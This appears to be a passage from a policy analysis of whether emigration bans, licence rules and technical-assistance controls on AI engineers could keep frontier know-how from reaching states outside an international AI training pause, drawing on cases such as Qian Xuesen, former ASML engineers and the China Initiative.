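The argument could hold even if parts of it failed. If exit bans always worked, it would not matter whether a control still applied to people abroad. A non-participating state with no chips could not train a large model even if it hired a whole team.

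### Finding the people who matter

Governments could find most of the people who know how to train a frontier model by using published contributor lists and demanding staff lists from labs that don't publish any. Scher and colleagues think top researchers are few enough that tracking "a significant fraction of them" may be feasible. Officials would also need old staff lists, since retired engineers know how to do this too.

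Finding out who intends to leave is much harder, which matters because human rights law favours restrictions based on evidence about a particular person. The best evidence on who would go comes from Russia, where scientists' pay collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed physicists, biologists and chemists there, and about a fifth said they would consider working in states such as Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria.

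Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less likely to consider such a move, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as likely as the others to consider it, so a government that chose whom to watch by weapons experience would not have picked out the people more likely to leave. Age, sex and address could have predicted departures slightly better, but they are poor grounds for taking away someone's freedom.

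Officials could not easily have spotted some of the scientists who were willing to work for other countries. Igor Domaradskij, the former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes this account from his memoir. It also reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and that nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

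An idled AI engineer who joins a lab in a non-participating state might be easier to notice, because the lab can advertise openly and its new staff will probably tell their friends. A duty to report foreign job offers would also help, at least with engineers who mean to obey the law.

### Binding each engineer at home

Controls do not bind every engineer today, since nothing stops Ana or Bo. They could if the United States adopted a licence rule that covered Ana and a post-employment duty that covered Bo, Britain adopted a similar duty that covered Dev, and China put Chen on its approval list. Some engineers might leave before all three governments had acted.

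A government willing to use force can keep one person from leaving. The United States did this to Qian Xuesen (also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen), a Chinese rocket scientist who had worked on secret American military projects and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In June 1950 the Army revoked his clearance over alleged Communist ties, and two weeks later he decided to go back to China. Immigration officials found that they could deport him, but the government kept him in the country for another five years. He could not leave Los Angeles County without permission, and FBI agents followed him and his family. The Christian Science Monitor's *The forgotten 'spy' case of a rocket scientist* presumes that officials thought he knew too much. Part of the aim was to let his technical knowledge go out of date.

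The order kept Qian in California while it lasted, but it did not reduce his ability. He kept teaching, without access to classified work, and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, which reviewers immediately recognised as a major contribution to control theory, according to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*. In August 1955 the government lifted the travel ban in exchange for American pilots China had captured during the Korean War. Qian sailed in September and went on to lead China's missile programme, which built the Dongfeng missiles. Dan Kimball, a navy under-secretary who had tried for years to keep him in the country, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

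China also received Soviet missiles and advisers in the late 1950s, so nobody can say how much of its progress was due to Qian. But his case suggests that delaying an expert's departure may do little to reduce his value to another country. American rocketry from 1950 was still very useful in 1955 to a country that had almost none, and Qian's general ability did not go out of date.

In AI, five more years of research would make an engineer's knowledge much more outdated. If efficiency triples each year, as estimated, a five-year-old training recipe would be about 243 times less efficient than the best one. During a successful pause, though, Bo's know-how would lose little of its value however long the United States held him.

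Confinement also might not stop a scientist from sending designs abroad. Early in 1955, Qian escaped FBI surveillance and got out a note, intended for the Chinese government, asking for help in leaving.

### Reaching engineers who are already abroad

ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has struggled to enforce former employees' obligations in other countries. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, completing it in early 2025. These machines print the finest circuits on advanced chips. ASML had been the only company able to make them, and it told Reuters it had never sold one to a customer in China.

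In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad. It offered recruits a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan, or about $420,000, and help buying a home. Recently retired engineers born in China were prime targets because they knew sensitive details but had fewer professional ties to hold them back. Two current Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that recruiters from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that helps coordinate the project, had been approaching them since at least 2020.

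One veteran engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and his new employers told him to call them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know they were there. Two other people told Reuters that China had given passports to some recruits who were naturalised citizens of other countries and let them keep both nationalities, which Chinese law forbids.

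European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, and the company says it can't restrict where they work. They still owe the company confidentiality, but this duty has proved difficult to enforce across borders. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with support from the Chinese government, according to court documents cited by Reuters.

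Reuters relied mainly on anonymous sources and could not determine whether ASML had sued anyone involved in the Shenzhen project. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) cites a prominent China watcher who suggested the affair was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. But the engineers seem to have been free to take the jobs, so the case provides evidence about confidentiality clauses but little about how well a ban on the work would have held. A ban would still have faced the same two obstacles, because false names make a breach hard to discover and a government that wants the engineers can protect them from a foreign court.

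A commercial lab in India might have no reason to hide its staff, because the work would be legal there. American prosecutors could find Ana easily but would struggle to bring her back, since extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Her savings and her wish to visit home would give prosecutors some leverage, as with the former intelligence staff who settled over their work for the Emirates. They would have much less leverage over Dev, who would be at home in India.

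### Getting every participating state to apply the controls

Engineers can leave through whichever participating state has the weakest controls. If China lets Chen attend a conference in London and Britain does not check where he goes next, he can travel on to a non-participating state even though he is on China's list. The 2025 treaty draft does not require states to restrict anyone's departure, so each government would decide how strict to be and whether to relax its controls when they became inconvenient.

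After 1951 the United States barred about 150 Chinese people whose technical skills might have helped China from leaving, according to the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy. *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*, a 1954 State Department memorandum by Drumright, described the bans as a handicap to American diplomats in Geneva, who were trying to free Americans held in China. The Justice and Defense departments would not review the cases unless the State Department promised to use the detained Chinese in the bargaining.

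An interdepartmental committee had already recommended a stricter test: the government would hold people only if their return "would substantially injure" American defence. An initial review suggested that most of them could leave, according to the U.S. State Department's *Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at the Geneva Conference*. After 24 March 1955 only Qian's order was still in force, and the government revoked it in August, as the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* records.

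Officials had therefore decided that getting Americans home mattered more than what most of these people knew. Participating states would face similar choices during a pause. India could ask Britain to let Dev go during negotiations over trade or prisoners. A British minister might well decide that one engineer was not worth a quarrel, but fifty such decisions could give India a team.

China has the strongest powers to stop engineers at the border, but its partners could not easily check how it used those powers. American officials who doubted that China was stopping its engineers from leaving would find it harder to justify restricting Ana.

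### How know-how travels without engineers

The ASML case supports the premise that know-how travels mainly with people. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans, even though China could buy parts from older machines. AI know-how may be easier to share remotely, because the product is software and an engineer can examine a failed training run on a screen.

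Concern about Russian weapons scientists also moved away from emigration. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the "brain drain" increasingly involved training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The National Academies, an American scientific body, warned that hostile governments could also get information from scientists who travelled, or over the internet. It added that damage could come from one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working in the United States and Britain.

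#### Remote work

Ana could advise the lab in Bangalore by video call from San Francisco, and an exit ban wouldn't stop her. A technical-assistance control would cover the calls, since it applies wherever she gives the help. Investigators would have to discover the calls first, perhaps from payments or messages, which would be harder than noticing that she had emigrated. But if they found them, they could arrest her, which they couldn't do if she had moved to India.

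Remote advice is probably also less useful to the foreign lab. An adviser who sees only selected results for a few hours a week will miss problems that somebody in the office would catch. This disadvantage shrinks if the lab gives her full access to its code and training records, and many engineers already work remotely with that kind of access.

#### Published methods

Much of what a frontier lab does is already public. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found papers describing 36 improvements to pre-training (the first and usually most expensive stage of training a language model) that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 improvements he catalogued for its model. The share of borrowed ideas may be higher than these figures suggest, because developers tend to cite their own work.

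Scher thinks that if the best labs neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to rely on the open-source community, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. A lab in Bangalore could learn most of the basic methods this way without hiring anybody from San Francisco. It would lack the latest unpublished methods and the experience of making everything work together on thousands of chips. These matter a lot to a company racing its competitors, but a lead of a few months is a weak reason to restrict people's movement for ten years. The case for restriction is stronger if the unpublished methods include those that matter most at large scale.

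#### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do some of the work that a foreign lab might hire an idled engineer to do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

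In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

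An outside test gave a less impressive result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and companies have since released stronger models.

These results suggest that AI systems can do many hours of an engineer's work but are less reliable at judging which ideas deserve an expensive training run. That judgment is a large part of what Bo could sell. With good AI systems, a few engineers like him might do what once took a much larger team, so each one who got through the controls would matter more.

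Participating states could limit this by denying outsiders access to their best models. Scher and colleagues mention such a ban as a possible further step, but it could not cover models whose weights people have already downloaded. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that restrictions on human researchers would become far less effective if AI systems learned to do the whole job. Scher similarly concludes that AI research would then need only computing power, whereas most of it now needs experts as well.

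### Whether a small team could do much with few chips

Early research on a new method often needs very little hardware. Barnett estimated the computing power used in the original experiments for each of the 36 improvements. About half needed less than the equivalent of 8 H100s, which is half the size of the largest cluster that the treaty draft would leave unmonitored. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. A small group in Bangalore could do this kind of work with about $250,000 of equipment at 2025 prices, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

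The estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts, earlier trials and most later tests at larger scale. He also had no data from closed labs such as OpenAI. However, researchers with few chips would probably waste less computing than the ones he studied. The amount of hardware typically used to develop a new method also roughly doubles each year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

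#### Why scale still matters

A method that works on 8 chips may be of little use until somebody applies it on thousands. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefits of better algorithms depend heavily on scale. It estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of tens of thousands for builders at the computing frontier, and by far less for smaller builders. Large improvements can also look modest in small trials, so a lab with few chips might not recognise its best idea.

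*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this in a simple model. A system's capability is its algorithm quality multiplied by its computing power, as long as algorithm quality is the smaller of the two. Once they are equal, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at the square of the computing power. With 10 units of computing power, for example, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 changes nothing until the lab gets more chips.

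If AI worked like this, a country without chips would gain little from hiring Bo. But the same paper offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. During a pause, engineers in non-participating states might look for methods that suit small clusters, and might find some.

#### Training a finished model

DeepSeek-V3 shows how far skill can make up for a shortage of chips. Its developers reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Meta used about 30.8 million hours on H100s for a Llama model that performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is right, DeepSeek's engineers needed about one-eleventh of the chip time that Meta's did.

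Even so, 2.8 million chip-hours would take almost 20 years on 16 chips and under four months on 1,000. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, which a non-participating state could easily afford if someone would sell it the chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A state outside the pause might not hide its chips at all. The draft treaty would deny such a state new chips but still let outsiders rent monitored chips in participating states, although the draft mentions banning this as an option. As a last resort, participating states could sabotage or attack a project that aims at superintelligence. It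 is hard to imagine them doing this to India, because it has nuclear weapons.

Controls on chips therefore probably limit a foreign project more than controls on engineers do. But a shortage of chips also makes engineers more valuable. A state that has 1,000 chips and wants the results that 11,000 would produce has a strong reason to hire people who know how to get by with less computing power. If the project smuggled in enough chips, the shortage of experienced engineers might be the main remaining obstacle.

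### The share of leavers that the controls would have to stop

Suppose that a pause idles N engineers, that a share p of them would leave for frontier jobs outside it, and that T of them would be enough for a capable team. Without controls, Np people would leave. If the controls stop a share s, then Np(1 − s) get through. To keep that number from exceeding T, the controls must stop at least this share of the leavers:

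s = 1 − T/(Np)

With N = 10,000 and T = 50, the controls must stop half of the 100 leavers if 1 percent would leave. They must stop 75 percent of the 200 leavers if 2 percent would leave, and 90 percent of the 500 if 5 percent would. The table adds other values of T and a much higher p.

| Engineers needed (T) | p = 1% (100 leavers) | p = 2% (200 leavers) | p = 5% (500 leavers) | p = 20% (2,000 leavers) |
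|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 150 | None | 25% | 70% | 92.5% |
| 200 | None | None | 60% | 90% |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the formula is a simplification. For example, a team of 49 would not be harmless. If several countries competed for the same engineers, each might get too few, but the best engineers would get the best offers, so those who got through could be more useful than average.

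#### How many engineers make a team?

The shortest of the published contributor lists, for Kimi K2, has 168 names, well above 50. This suggests that T = 50 is too low and overstates how successful the controls need to be.

However, the lists include people who did very little, and a lab in Bangalore could hire local engineers for much of the work. T is only the number of experienced people the lab would have to bring in from participating states. David Luan's "sub-150" figure covers the whole field, so it doesn't indicate team size. If those 150 are the people who matter and 5 percent of them would leave, only seven or eight would go. Controls that stopped about a third of those leaving could keep a country that needed five from getting enough. If AI systems do more of the work, T could fall towards 10, and the controls would have to stop nearly everyone.

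#### How many would go?

About a fifth of the scientists in the Russian survey would consider a move. That is a high figure, but considering a move is much easier than making one. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. Many of those who left had become traders or handymen in Russian cities.

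The Chinese scientists whom the United States had detained were much more willing to go. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 752 to Geneva* counted 129 people under departure bans in March 1955, of whom 36 (28 percent) had left by about the time Qian sailed, roughly six months later. However, they were going home, as Dev would be, whereas Ana would be moving to a foreign country for a job.

A range of 1 to 5 percent could be too low, because India is a far more attractive place to work than North Korea and a job at a commercial lab carries none of the stigma of a weapons programme. But idled engineers are much richer than Russian scientists were in the 1990s, and many could find other well-paid work at home.

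#### Lowering the number who want to leave

Governments can also reduce p. According to the Wilson Center, 12 percent of the Russian scientists who had received Western grants would consider working in one of the four states, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the same survey, found that Russian grants had no such effect.

This evidence is encouraging but weaker than an experiment, because the grants were not assigned at random and scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or closer ties to the West. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, where many nuclear weapons scientists worked. The programme that gave the grants also funded the survey evaluating them. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) argued that the aid had kept weapons institutes going.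 Paying idle AI labs could have a similar drawback, because it would keep their teams together and ready to restart.

Suppose offers of good work had the same proportional effect on AI engineers and cut p from 5 percent to 2.4 percent. With N = 10,000, the number of leavers would fall from 500 to 240. Controls that stopped 80 percent of them would let through 48 people, just under the assumed team of 50, instead of 100.

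Stopping 80 percent would still be difficult without exit bans. Suppose China had a fifth of the engineers, roughly its share of the published contributor lists, and stopped 95 percent of those who tried to leave. If the other participating states stopped half of theirs, the overall rate would be only 59 percent. To reach 80 percent, they would have to stop about 76 percent. A licence rule enforced by a few prosecutions might deter Ana, but it would do much less to stop Dev from going home.

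## Talent flight caused by the controls

The controls could make more engineers want to leave. Some who would have stayed for years may go as soon as they hear that their government plans to restrict them. Engineers already abroad may decide not to return, and foreign engineers may decide not to come. If enough of these people end up in non-participating states, the controls could cause a greater loss of know-how than they prevent.

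### Leaving early, staying away and never coming

An engineer may leave before a control takes effect because she doesn't want to lose the chance to leave later. Suppose that moving to Bangalore would cost Ana $200,000, including what she would give up in San Francisco. She sees a 30 percent chance that the move will turn out to be worth $1 million to her and a 70 percent chance that it will be worth nothing. She expects to know which in two years.

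If the engineer moves now, her expected gain is $300,000 minus the $200,000 cost of moving, or $100,000. If she waits, she pays for the move only if it is worth making, so her expected gain is 30 percent of $800,000, or $240,000. She therefore waits. But if Congress announces that engineers like her may not leave after 1 January, she gains nothing by waiting and does better to move now.

Experts are most likely to leave before a control takes effect if it is announced in advance. Michigan's inventors had no warning when noncompetes became enforceable, but only because the legislature changed the law by accident. A democracy normally debates a law for months, and engineers who already have foreign offers are best placed to leave during that time.

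East Germany is an extreme example of how quickly people can react to the prospect of exit controls. In the summer of 1961, many East Germans feared that the government would soon close the border with West Berlin. About 19,000 people left for the West in June and about 30,000 in July, and the border closed on 13 August. The fear of missing the last chance to leave could also affect engineers in San Francisco, though they have far less reason to flee, and Bangalore is much harder to reach than West Berlin was.

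The incentive to leave early also depends on the type of control. An exit ban creates the strongest incentive, because it doesn't affect anyone already abroad. A licence rule that follows US citizens abroad creates no such incentive, since they would need the licence there too. A duty attached to a former post could make people resign before it takes effect. Congress could prevent this by backdating the duty, but that would deny people fair notice.

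Exit controls can discourage engineers who are already abroad from going home. A Chinese engineer in California who takes a job in Beijing may find that she needs permission to leave again, so she has to treat the move as permanent. During a pause, an exit ban meant to keep experts out of non-participating states could lead those already there to stay. An American at the lab in Bangalore who would otherwise come home after a year might stay if she could not leave again later.

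Students choose a field and a country before they have any know-how to protect. Some may avoid a career in which they could lose the right to travel, or a country that might later restrict their work. This loss takes years to appear and is hard to measure, because there are no records of people who decided not to apply. A shortage of new frontier engineers would not harm a pause, but participating states would still need people for safety research, monitoring and medical AI.

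*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) cites Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, who thinks that elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. A pause is meant to stop tacit knowledge from spreading, but if Li is right, the people with the most of it would be the hardest to keep from leaving.

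### Where AI researchers trained and where they work

The United States has the most to lose if foreign engineers stop coming. Studies of this migration often use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where that person comes from.

The best data on who stays come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which started with a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 59 percent worked at institutions in the United States, 11 percent in China and 10 percent in Europe. Among those at US institutions, only 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27 percent had earned it in China and 11 percent each in India and Europe.

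In the sample, 100 people had studied in China and were working in the United States in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang looked for them again in 2025 and found 87 still at US institutions, 10 in China and 3 elsewhere. The 87 stayed despite visa delays, a pandemic, and what many Chinese researchers described as a cloud of suspicion over their work. This is good evidence that hostile policies need not cause a mass departure, but the sample is small and consists of people who were established enough in 2019 to publish at a selective conference.

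Of the ten who went back to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The United States is weaker at attracting new researchers. By NeurIPS 2022, nearly half of the sampled authors had taken their first degree in China. The share working at Chinese institutions had more than doubled to 28 percent, while the share at US institutions had fallen to 42 percent. The 2022 sample also suggested that more Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China. Even so, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US organisations that year had graduated from Chinese universities, according to Paulson Institute figures cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn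 between promise, politics*.

More recent figures cover a much larger group but leave out China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from Zeki to count people who publish AI research, invent things or release models. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of them, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520. More of them still moved to the United States than left, but the net inflow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The inflow figures are twelve-month rolling averages, apparently of people per month, so the 2025 figure would mean a net gain of about 312 people over the year.

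Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the report's chapter, uses the same data to report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year alone. But the chapter measures arrivals minus departures, which can fall sharply when more people leave, even if arrivals hardly change. This net figure is also very small relative to the 220,520 people already there.

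India had the largest net outflow in 2025, at 16.9, while the United Kingdom gained 5.2 on the same measure. India's outflow is worrying if it stays outside the pause, because many Indian engineers now live in participating states and could leave the pause by moving back to a country they already know.

#### DeepSeek's authors

China can also build frontier models with people who have never worked abroad. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. The group included 10 of the 31 people named on all seven papers.

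Eighty of the authors had some American affiliation, and they were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them are now in China. Among all authors who moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Time spent in the United States did not predict who would stay, and most of the 13 people who spent five or more years there also went back.

These figures seem to contradict the Carnegie result because each study's sample was skewed towards its finding. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were working in the United States, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would be expected to live in China. We can't use the Hoover data to estimate how likely a Chinese researcher in California is to return home, but they show that a country with good universities can recruit much of a frontier team at home.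 This limits what any control on foreign engineers could achieve.

### What happened after the China Initiative

The best-known study of how scientists react to government pressure concerns the China Initiative, a US programme that did not restrict travel. The Justice Department launched it in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, but often used it to pursue university scientists over undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. The department openly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted about two dozen. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest, but his research group had already broken up. The department abandoned the programme's name in early 2022.

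Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied its effects in *Caught in the Crossfire*. They used a database of scientific papers to follow scientists with Chinese surnames who had first published from a US institution, and counted those who later published only from China as having moved. They also ran an online survey between December 2021 and March 2022 and analysed answers from 1,304 Chinese-American academics, almost all in tenured or tenure-track posts.

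In the survey, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Junior faculty were more likely than full professors to consider leaving, and people who had won grants were more likely than those who had not. Fifty-one percent felt unsafe as researchers, and another 21 percent weren't sure whether they felt safe. But 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

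The survey probably overstates the fear. Professional associations passed on the invitation, so the response rate is unknown, and people affected by the programme had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that respondents who knew the survey's purpose may have adjusted their answers to fit it. Two other surveys from 2021 had broadly similar results, but in one, at five universities, only 32 percent had thought about moving to Asia, compared with 46 or 47 percent in this survey.

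#### How many actually left

Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief on the version of the study published in 2023, reports moves to all countries. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and they increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. The share of those leaving who went to China grew from 48 to 67 percent.

Departures had already been rising for years before 2018, however. The 2022 version of the study gives yearly counts only for moves to China. The counts for its four subject groups add up to 715 moves in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. Moves therefore grew by 49 percent in the three years before the programme began and 40 percent in the three years after. In engineering and computer science, the group closest to AI, they rose from 110 to 196 and then to 298. The programme may well have pushed people out, but these counts do not show that moves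 to China grew at a faster percentage rate after it began.

The counts have other limits. They do not account for growth in the number of Chinese scientists working in the United States. The pandemic changed travel and family decisions in 2020 and 2021, and China was spending more on research throughout the period. The counts also mostly miss people at companies that publish little, who would include many frontier engineers. Xie and colleagues stress that those who returned were a very small share of all Chinese-American scientists and engineers.

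The survey is more relevant to a training pause than the trend is. Most respondents had not faced prosecution, yet many had thought about leaving because of what happened to people like them. A government that stopped a few engineers at the airport could frighten thousands of others it did not intend to stop, particularly if most of those stopped had the same nationality.

Departures from the United States have reportedly continued. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) attributes them to hostile American policy, uncertain funding and larger research budgets in China. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a 2024 survey in which Chinese graduate students in American science and engineering programmes split about evenly between staying and returning, and contrasts this with an 87 percent stay rate a decade earlier. The earlier figure covers people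 who had completed doctorates rather than graduate students in general, so the true change may be smaller.

### Reactions to China's travel approvals

Most commentary on the effects of China's travel approvals is prediction. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times in May 2026 warned that the rule could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers. In September, The Business Times expected the extension of the rule to families to have a further "chilling effect". Neither article named anyone who had changed plans.

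Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* describes how the controls could encourage engineers who want to work abroad to leave while they are still too junior for the list, and discourage those already abroad from returning. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of bringing talent home, but joked that "these might be one way journeys", a possibility that a Chinese engineer in California could reasonably take seriously.

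Keeping the lists secret could lead more people to leave early. Engineers can look up what Taiwan's rule covers, but someone in China who is about to lead an important project can't tell whether success will put her on a list. She might leave even if officials would never have restricted her.

The limited evidence points to return to China rather than flight, but it is too early to count for much. Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, reported that a growing number of AI researchers were going back to China. The article appeared about a week after news of the approvals, so the researchers it describes had presumably decided to return before they knew about them. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a Financial Times commentary from July, said that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley.

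China could therefore be losing some people because of its travel rules while gaining more overall. Separating the two effects would require knowing how many engineers left or returned before and after May 2026, and how many would have done so without the rules. The AI Index doesn't provide these figures because its data on people exclude China. If fewer young Chinese engineers returned, the drop would probably take several years to appear in publication records.

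#### People who moved over other policies

A few individual cases from the United States are public. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. He wrote on his website that his disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of the decision. The company had just barred businesses under Chinese control from using its models, and this policy helped to drive him away even though it applied only to customers. He moved to another American-owned lab, so the United States did not lose him.

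Kai Chen, a Canadian who worked on models at OpenAI, had lived in the United States for 12 years when the government refused her a green card in April 2025. She planned to keep working for the company from Vancouver. OpenAI thought a problem with her paperwork might have caused the refusal, so the case may have had little to do with nationality. Still, when an employee can no longer live in the country, a lab can keep her on remotely if the law allows it.

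### Pay, chips and colleagues

However, engineers may care more about their work than about restrictions they may never encounter. The Carnegie follow-up supports this, since most of the Chinese researchers in its sample stayed in the United States through six difficult years. American companies also offer very high pay, which may persuade engineers to put up with a good deal of paperwork. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta offered bonuses of $100 million to experts from other companies, and that one founder claimed to have received an offer from Meta of $1.25 billion over about four years.

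Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a newspaper in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Western countries should not copy China's controls. It recommends better funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed security rules.

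But a pause would remove much of what keeps engineers where they are. Researchers stayed in the United States partly because its labs had the most chips, the best colleagues and the most ambitious projects. If those labs stopped frontier training, an engineer who wanted to do that work could find it only outside the participating states. The 87 percent retention rate between 2019 and 2025 is therefore a poor predictor of how many would stay after their projects closed.

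Labs outside the participating states would have trouble buying chips, and an engineer used to working with tens of thousands of them might not enjoy a job with a few hundred. Participating states could also offer well-paid work on safety or medicine with plenty of computing power. The appeal of leaving would probably differ from person to person. Someone who loves training the largest possible models may have the strongest reason to leave, and may also be one of the people a foreign lab most wants.

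#### Where the leavers go

Talent flight also matters less to a pause when people go to another participating state. If Bo reacts to a new American rule by moving to Hangzhou, the United States loses an engineer, but Bo still can't lawfully train a frontier model, so the move would weaken the pause only if China stopped enforcing the agreement. American officials may still mind the loss very much for economic and military reasons. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, calls openness to foreign talent the main advantage of the American system and argues that recent policies have narrowed it.

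In the published version of the study by Xie and colleagues, 67 percent of those who left the United States in 2021 went to China. If China joined a pause, at most a third of a similar group would end up outside it, and probably fewer, since many of those who went elsewhere would choose countries that had also joined. The share would be much higher among Indian engineers who went home, and higher among engineers of any nationality who left to continue frontier training.

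### When departures cancel the gain

Suppose that a pause idles 10,000 engineers and that, without controls, 2 percent of them, or 200, would take frontier jobs in non-participating states. Controls that stop 75 percent of these people would prevent 150 from taking those jobs. Now suppose that the announcement of the controls drives out additional people who would otherwise have stayed, and that one in five of them ends up doing frontier work in a non-participating state. If 750 people, or 7.5 percent of the workforce, leave because of the announcement, 150 of them end up doing such work, which cancels the gain from the controls.

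In general, let p be the share who would go without controls, s the share of those whom the controls stop, and q the share of the additional leavers who end up in frontier jobs outside the pause. The controls keep a share ps of the workforce. If a share x leaves because of them, qx ends up outside, so the gain is gone when

x = ps/q

The number of engineers drops out. The table gives x for p = 2 percent.

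| Additional leavers who go to non-participating states (q) | Controls stop 50% | Controls stop 75% | Controls stop 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% | 7.5% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 3% | 3.6% |

The share of additional leavers who go to non-participating states, q, has more effect than the quality of the controls. If q were one half, even controls that stopped 90 percent of the original group would fail once another 3.6 percent of the workforce had left. Participating states could keep q low by making it easy to move among themselves, because people who only wanted to escape a strict government could then go to another participating state.

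#### Is 7.5 percent a lot?

In the Carnegie sample, 13 of 100 people left the United States over six years, a little over 2 percent a year. Losing an additional 7.5 percent at once would equal more than three years of departures at that rate. A mild control, such as a duty to report foreign jobs, seems unlikely to cause a loss that large, but an exit ban announced six months ahead plausibly could.

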